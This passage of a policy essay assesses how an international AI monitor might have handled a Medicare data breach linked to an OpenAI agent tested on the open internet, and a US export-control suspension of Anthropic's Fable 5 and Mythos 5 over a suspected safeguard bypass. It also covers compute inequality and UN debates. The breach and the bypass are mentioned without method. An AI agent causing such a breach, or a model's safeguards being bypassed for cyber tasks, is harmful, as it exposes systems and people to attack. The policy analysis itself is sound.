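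Binding reporting would have saved more time. If companies had to notify an affected state within, say, 72 hours of recording an incident, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. This assumes that the rule covered minor breaches, since a duty limited to serious harm might well not have covered this one, which exposed no personal data. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason not to look hard, so the rule would also need to make companies search their records regularly.

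Australia could achieve much of this alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres planned there, and the developers still need official clearance, which gives Australia leverage. A country without such projects has less leverage and would gain more from an international duty, but only if the United States enforced that duty on American companies.

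Power over access is the most speculative of the three designs. To prevent the breach, a body with this power would have had to impose conditions before 18 June, such as requiring companies to keep agents off the open internet during tests. It would also have needed to know about an unreleased OpenAI agent weeks before the attack on Hugging Face alarmed governments. By August the body could have ordered OpenAI to suspend similar tests, which might have protected others but not Medicare.

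### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted the Anthropic models through export controls, which a country can impose without any other country's consent. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would come under these controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The controls applied to every location outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. They covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. An American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government, whose *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

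The official reason for the ban was national security. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, so its account does not show that the government overreacted. Still, a ban by nationality fits the stated problem poorly, because an American criminal could use the same bypass. The ban makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services.

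Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Biometric Update, they stayed off for 18 days, which would be until about the end of June. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so customers could switch to a weaker system.

The order blocked foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. There is no public sign that the US government consulted those governments first or offered them any way to appeal. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" only a few days later. The EU's AI Act did not help European users, because it regulates developers that offer models in Europe but does not oblige an American company to keep offering one.

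If better identity checks had let Anthropic verify nationality, Americans could have kept using the models while foreigners waited. The ban might then have lasted longer, because fewer American customers would have had a reason to complain. Identity checks also require companies to collect sensitive personal data, and someone has to decide how people can challenge a refusal.

### What a monitor could have changed for Anthropic's users

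Voluntary reporting would probably have made little difference. Anthropic could have reported the suspected bypass to a monitoring body, and testers from several countries could have given a second opinion on how serious it was. But the US government did not need their agreement, and it might have forbidden Anthropic to share the details with foreigners.

A binding duty could apply to governments as well as companies. A member that cut off foreign access to a model for safety reasons would have to notify the body, explain why and estimate how long the restriction would last. Hospitals and government departments abroad could then decide whether to wait or switch to another model. The body's experts could examine the evidence in confidence. It is uncertain whether this would have shortened the 18 days, because governments usually insist on an exception for national security, which the United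 States would very likely have used.

An international monitor that could only restrict models might have confirmed the American decision and extended it to everyone, which would at least have treated all users alike. Or it might have ordered a narrower measure, such as disabling the cybersecurity functions until Anthropic had fixed the bypass. A monitor that could restore access would have had to overrule American export controls, which the US government would be very unlikely to accept. A more realistic rule would let a national restriction lapse after a fixed period unless independent experts found the danger real.

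Australia would have needed a monitor that could restrain an American company, while Anthropic's foreign users would have needed one that could restrain the American government. The second kind is much harder to create, but it may matter more to countries deciding whether to join, since their governments and businesses use foreign models every day.

### How unequal access is

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth or so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes these figures, which are based on where the machines are located, from a 2025 study by the research organisation Epoch AI. A Kenyan company can rent American chips, but its work then depends on an American supplier and American export rules.

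The paper also uses a 2024 classification that divides countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suitable for training advanced models. The "Compute South" has chips that can run finished models but are less suited to training them, and the "Compute Desert" has neither kind. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips, so most countries belong to the Compute Desert.

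Finished models are spreading faster than chips. The price of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University figures that the paper cites. GPT-3.5 is now far behind the frontier, so this drop shows wide access only to older abilities. Being able to run a model cheaply also does not enable a country to train one in its own languages or adapt one to its own laws.

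The June suspension showed that a government can use a model without controlling it. Any government that relied on Fable 5 over the internet lost access overnight because of the American order, which would not have affected a government running a downloaded model on its own machines.

### Demands at the United Nations

Many governments outside the leading AI states wanted to discuss this dependence when they met in New York in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven of them. The two journalists chose short excerpts, which show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

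Several governments asked to help write the rules for AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI would affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape its rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted an African stake in those rules and linked it to the continent's critical minerals. Minerals may give some African countries a little bargaining power, but several producers would have to act together to threaten to withhold them.

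Poorer countries already take part in some of the technical work. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at an International Telecommunication Union meeting on security standards in June came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, including all 17 delegations from Sub-Saharan Africa. The meeting could influence how companies identify AI agents, for example, but not whether a country may use a frontier model.

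Other requests were for material support. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a proposed fund for building countries' AI capacity, and South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits.

Some governments were wary of control itself. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in a statement he delivered for the president that his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A larger fund or more seats might win over Bangladesh, but Milei objects to governments having the power at all.

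Pakistan took a position between these. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council the same week that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but he warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He was concerned that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control everyone else's access. Amodei had called for pacing frontier AI eleven days earlier, and in June an American order had cut Pakistan off from his company's models.

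### Restriction without exclusion

A state that fears exclusion has good reason to refuse a monitor that can restrict models. If the monitor stopped new models worldwide, the countries and companies that already had the best ones would keep their advantage. If it restricted access country by country, a poorer state could lose a tool that its competitors still used. The state also cannot be sure that the monitor would judge a Chinese or American model only by how dangerous it is.

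But wider access without monitoring can spread the danger to the same states, because users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Countries with few security specialists may be least able to handle the attacks that such models make easier. Even a rich country may fail to notice an intruder for months, as the Medicare breach showed.

Restrictions can also push users to where no one can monitor them. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This is only indirect evidence about countries, because an employee can get around an office rule much more easily than a state can build a data centre. A closer example is China's DeepSeek, which worked under severe chip restrictions and released a downloadable model that it claimed could rival the leading systems.

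The monitor could ease the conflict by dealing only with the largest models. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A similar limit would not affect most users in poorer countries, since the models they can run themselves are usually much smaller. But it would also give the monitor little oversight of modified copies, which take hardly any computing power to make.

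*The Open-Weight Paradox* links access to oversight more directly. Its first option is monitored cloud services, subsidised so that users have less reason to go elsewhere. The second, the paper's preferred option, is to let models circulate freely and rely on its proposed checks inside chips. The cloud option could start sooner because it needs no new hardware. But whoever runs the cloud can switch it off, so a subsidy alone would not protect a country from another cutoff like the one in June. The offer would be more convincing if the monitor used suppliers in several countries and no single government could suspend a member.

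Singapore's proposed UN convention would begin with comparable testing methods and reports of incidents across borders. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested separate institutions for technical standards and for verification, modelled on the telecommunication union and the IAEA. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration of support organised by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action. The legislators argue that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into public services and infrastructure but have no say in how companies design or release it. The proposal would give those countries a voice and warnings, but testing and reporting alone would not give them chips or models. The Congolese-backed fund could fill part of that gap. Tying its payments to participation in incident reporting would repeat the nuclear bargain, in which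 countries accept inspection in return for access.

Access could also vary with the user and the danger. The legal scholar Federico Fusco proposes that a developer confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious cyber capabilities, assess the risk, and limit who can use the most dangerous functions. These duties would apply only if the exposure to harm were also serious. OpenAI and Anthropic already have programmes that give selected users stronger cyber tools after identity checks, but each company sets its own criteria and decides when to withdraw access.

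A monitor could set common criteria and hear appeals, so that a hospital security team in Karachi could qualify on the same terms as one in Boston. This would answer part of Dar's complaint without giving the tools to everyone. It would work only if the supplier's government accepted the monitor's decisions, because an export order could otherwise exclude a user whom the company and the monitor had both approved.
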